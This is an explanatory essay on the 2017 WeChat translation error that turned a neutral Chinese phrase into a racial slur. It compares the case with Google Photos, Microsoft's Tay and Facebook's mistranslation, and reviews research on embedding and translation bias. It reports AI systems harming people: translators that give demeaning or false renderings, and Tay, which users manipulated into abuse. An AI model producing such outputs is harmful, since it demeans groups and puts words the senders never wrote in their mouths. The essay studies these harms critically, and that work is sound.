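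The one passage on swearing in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* concerns the opposite error. An English driver writes that "no one fucking knows" he got out of his car. Five of six draft translations kept the swear word in Chinese, but the companion model, which merges the drafts, left it out. The report praises this as conveying the emphasis without literal profanity, although the Chinese has no emphasis left and means only that nobody saw him. Training a Chinese-to-English system on such translations would carry the same risk as training it on softened subtitles.

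## How the incident fits the early debate on AI bias

In October 2017 Gizmodo presented the WeChat story as part of a run of cases in which software had picked up prejudice from people. The Irish Times mostly related it to racism in China, and Sixth Tone related it to both.

### Prejudiced machines or racism in China

Sixth Tone noted that Twitter users had taught an AI account to support Hitler in 2016, a reference to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It also cited a report on racial bias in software that US courts use, presumably *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Its example from China was a 2016 detergent advert in which a Black man is "washed" into a light-skinned Chinese man. It added that the skincare brand Dove had apologised for something similar the Saturday before James's message, though Dove is an international brand and so an odd example for a story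 about China.

Gizmodo focused on the machines and concluded that they were "learning the worst of what we offer". The Irish Times called the error the latest in a series of racial incidents in China. Besides the advert, it listed *Wolf Warrior 2*, a hit film that featured James and contained racist tropes, and a museum exhibition in Wuhan that paired photographs of Africans with photographs of animals with similar expressions.

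Somebody chose the offensive image in each of those Chinese cases, whereas WeChat's slur was an English word that nobody is known to have chosen. Chinese racism would explain the slur directly only if the translation system had learned from Chinese insults such as *heigui*, and that is one of several hypotheses.

The Chinese context is still relevant because the stereotype of laziness circulated in Chinese as well as in English. Global Voices, which covers online media worldwide, reported that the detergent company Qiaobi withdrew its advert and apologised but accused foreign critics of overreacting. Many Chinese web users agreed and put the offence down to cultural difference. Two anthropology students replied that anti-Black racism had become so normal in China that many people no longer saw it. Their examples included hostile posts on WeChat and a nationalist cartoon that drew Africans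 as a lazy, stupid hippo. WeChat, unlike Qiaobi, apologised without blaming its critics.

James's account did not fully support either story. She found the translation disheartening but unsurprising, and told Sixth Tone that people in China had often touched and photographed her without her consent, even before she appeared in the film. But she also said she loved the country, where she had lived for five years, and wanted "more open discussion between Chinese people and black people". The Irish Times quoted her on the "craziness" and ignorance she had met but left out the rest, which made her seem to agree with its argument more than she did. Blavity, a US site for Black readers, took up her question of why the word was in the translator, which is a question about the company rather than about China or machines in general.

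### What researchers had already measured

Gizmodo's explanation drew on research into word embeddings. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often 300, which a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Two papers first posted in 2016 showed that these lists also reflect prejudice.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that Google had built from news articles. They searched it for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". The score for a pair $x$ and $y$ was

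$$S(x,y) = \cos(\vec{\text{she}} - \vec{\text{he}},\ \vec{x} - \vec{y})$$

which is close to 1 when the two differences point in the same direction. Pairs too far apart in meaning scored zero. The search found "sister" and "brother", as it should, but also "nurse" and "surgeon". Ten US crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs, and at least half of them called 29 pairs (19%) stereotyped. When the researchers removed the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, the share fell to 6%, and the embedding's score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

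The result closest to WeChat's error is in Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, and measured distances between words instead of reaction times. Each name $w$ got a score for how much closer it lay to a set $A$ of pleasant words than to a set $B$ of unpleasant ones:

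$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The researchers tested a word embedding built from a web crawl of about 840 billion words. They compared how strongly it associated 32 names common among European Americans and 32 common among African Americans with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. On average, the European American names were more strongly associated with the pleasant words, by 1.41 standard deviations. The gap between flowers and insects on the same measure was only slightly larger, at 1.50.

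Neither paper tested whether a translator would produce a slur. Both studied only English. They used embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas WeChat's translation of the phrase changed with the words around it. A name's closeness to unpleasant words is also a much milder fault than an obscenity. But months before James opened her colleague's message, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that popular online translators already contained some of the biases they had measured. They recommended that developers state explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, and a filter for slurs would be a crude version of that.

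Gizmodo's most striking example is harder to trace. It wrote that researchers working with Google News text in 2016 had found that "Emily" is to "Ebony" as "pancakes" are to "fried chicken", but named no researcher. The description fits Bolukbasi's team, but the analogies in their paper start from gendered words. Their short passage on race concerns occupations, with "lawyer" and "legislator" lying towards "whites" and "butler" and "footballer" towards "minorities". One of the team wrote in Social Media Collective's *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) that the study covered only gender and that work on racial bias was under way. Boston University's *Is Your Computer Sexist?*, from late that year, also describes them as just beginning to work on race. The analogy may have come from that early work, perhaps through an interview. Though plausible,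 it should not be cited as a finding of the 2016 paper.

### Google Photos, Tay and an arrest

The incident most similar to WeChat's in its harm happened in June 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. The usual explanation is that the system had learned from too few photographs of dark-skinned people, though Google never gave a full account. Google apologised and stopped the app from applying the label, even to gorillas, and the block was still in place more than two years later. If WeChat's engineers simply banned the N-word, they made the same kind of fix.

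Tay is a weaker comparison, although Sixth Tone made it first. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users deliberately got it to abuse several groups, partly by telling it to repeat racist statements. Microsoft had left Tay open to this kind of attack, but nobody has suggested that users attacked WeChat's translator. In both cases, a company released a text generator without an adequate check on its output.

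The third case was another mistranslation, in the same month as WeChat's. A Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him, questioned him for several hours and released him when they realised the mistake. Facebook apologised and said it was working to prevent such errors.

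In both mistranslations, the software attributed something to the sender that they had not written. James checked the original with a friend, but the police acted before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The outcomes differed more because of what the readers did than because of the quality of the translation software.

### Bias or an ordinary error

WeChat called the slur an "inappropriate translation", and there is a reasonable case for seeing it as only that. It appeared sporadically, and nobody intended it. Neural translators in 2017 made many mistakes unrelated to race, and WeChat corrected this one within days, as it might have fixed any other bug.

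The opposing case is that the mistranslation used the worst English slur for one group of people, and seemed to do so when the sentence was about being late or lazy. The fact that the error appeared only some of the time is a poor defence. An employer who rejects a third of Black applicants and a tenth of white applicants is biased, even though most of the Black applicants get through.

It also matters which wrong word came out. Translators don't choose words at random, and the slur was evidently a likely candidate for this phrase. If a translator with an English vocabulary of 30,000 words picked wrong nouns at random, it would produce the slur about once in 30,000 mistakes, yet James and two newsrooms all saw it on the same day.

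The claim that the errors fell on one group is uncertain, because neither *That's* nor *Sixth Tone* reported trying a comparison such as *bai laowai*, "white foreigner". Even if that phrase had also produced insults, the harm would have been unequal, because English has no word for white foreigners that is nearly as strong. The link to a stereotype of laziness is weaker still, because the newsrooms tried few sentences.

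Part of the disagreement is about the word "bias". Caliskan and colleagues note that in machine learning it can mean any prior information, which a system needs to act intelligently. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on such a bias. None of these definitions requires intent to harm. By these definitions, WeChat's output can be both an error, because it mistranslated the Chinese, and biased, because it turned a neutral phrase into a racial slur. Both words seem right if the slur came from associations in human writing, but "error" would mostly be enough if it came from a single bad dictionary entry.

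### Two kinds of harm

Two months after the incident, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, offered a way to discuss such cases without first settling their cause. In a keynote at Neural Information Processing Systems, the field's largest conference, she distinguished allocative harm from representational harm, Gizmodo reported. Allocative harm occurs when a system grants or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group along lines such as race, class or gender, according to a summary by Packt Hub, a technology site. It works slowly, through attitudes, and is harder to measure than allocative harm.

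By this test James suffered no allocative harm, since she lost no job, loan or flat. A regulator looking only for unequal decisions would have found nothing. But she clearly suffered representational harm, because an app she relied on at work described her with a racial slur. The main points in favour of "ordinary error" are that the slur was sporadic and unintended. These points matter for judging blame and how many people saw the slur, but they don't change what the message called her.

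The definition also suggests that the message itself did little harm of this kind, because one message that a friend corrects the same morning does little to subordinate anybody. The larger harm would come from the translator repeating the slur to users who could not read the Chinese and had no friend to ask, and nobody outside Tencent knows how many there were. The harm could also have become allocative. If James had believed the English and complained to an employer, her Chinese colleague might have lost her job over a sentence she never wrote, much as the Palestinian worker lost several hours of his freedom.

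In *Language (Technology) is Power*, their 2020 survey of research on bias in language software, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues complained that papers often left "bias" vague, and asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom. WeChat's mistranslation demeaned Black readers, and it put Chinese senders at risk by attributing to them a slur they had not written. Press coverage dealt almost entirely with the harm to Black readers.

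### The incident's later record

The most visible record of the incident is entry 216 in the AI Incident Database. The entry lists five news reports, all from 2017, but omits the first report, by That's Shanghai. It names "Black WeChat users" as the people harmed and does not mention senders. A program classified the case using an MIT taxonomy of AI risks, placing it in the "Exposure to toxic content" category under "Discrimination and Toxicity", with the AI as the main cause and the outcome unintentional. The taxonomy has a separate heading for unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, which would have better suited the argument for bias, but because the classification was automatic, it is weak evidence for either side.

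The incident's influence on research is harder to see. Work on bias in translation focused mainly on gender. *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation* (Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) reviews 34 papers and describes many studies of pronouns, professions and grammatical gender. A few of the 34 concern "exposure bias", a technical training problem unrelated to prejudice. The search was limited to papers that named an African or European language, but that included English, so a study of Chinese-to-English slurs could have qualified.

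The emphasis on gender is partly practical, because gender bias is easier to measure than slurs. A translator that turns "I am a professor" into German has to choose between *Professor* and *Professorin*, so researchers can count its choices in thousands of ordinary sentences. Slurs appear rarely, so researchers need either an enormous number of translations or a good guess about what text produces them.

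Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, did include race. They had open-source language models translate into English and compared the results with human translations. Their software flagged a translation if it differed clearly in meaning from the human version and the two also differed in certain sensitive words or names. A second model, acting as judge, then reviewed the flags:

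| Type of bias | Flagged | Confirmed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 798 | 395 |
| Sociocultural | 744 | 341 |
| Gender | 265 | 162 |
| Racial | 66 | 9 |
| Religious | 24 | 16 |
| Social | 5 | 5 |

Race had the lowest confirmation rate, at 14%, compared with 61% for gender. Even the nine race cases that the judge confirmed are doubtful, because when people checked 851 confirmed translations covering all types of bias, they found bias in only 299, or 35%. At that rate, they would find bias in about three of the nine. The low count might mean that racial bias in translation is now rare, or only that the test sentences, many of them from news, legal and medical texts, gave it few chances to appear.

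The research closest to James's experience is the later work on added toxicity by Costa-jussà and her colleagues at Meta. They counted racial slurs together with other obscenities and, like the database's software, treated the problem as one of offensive words.
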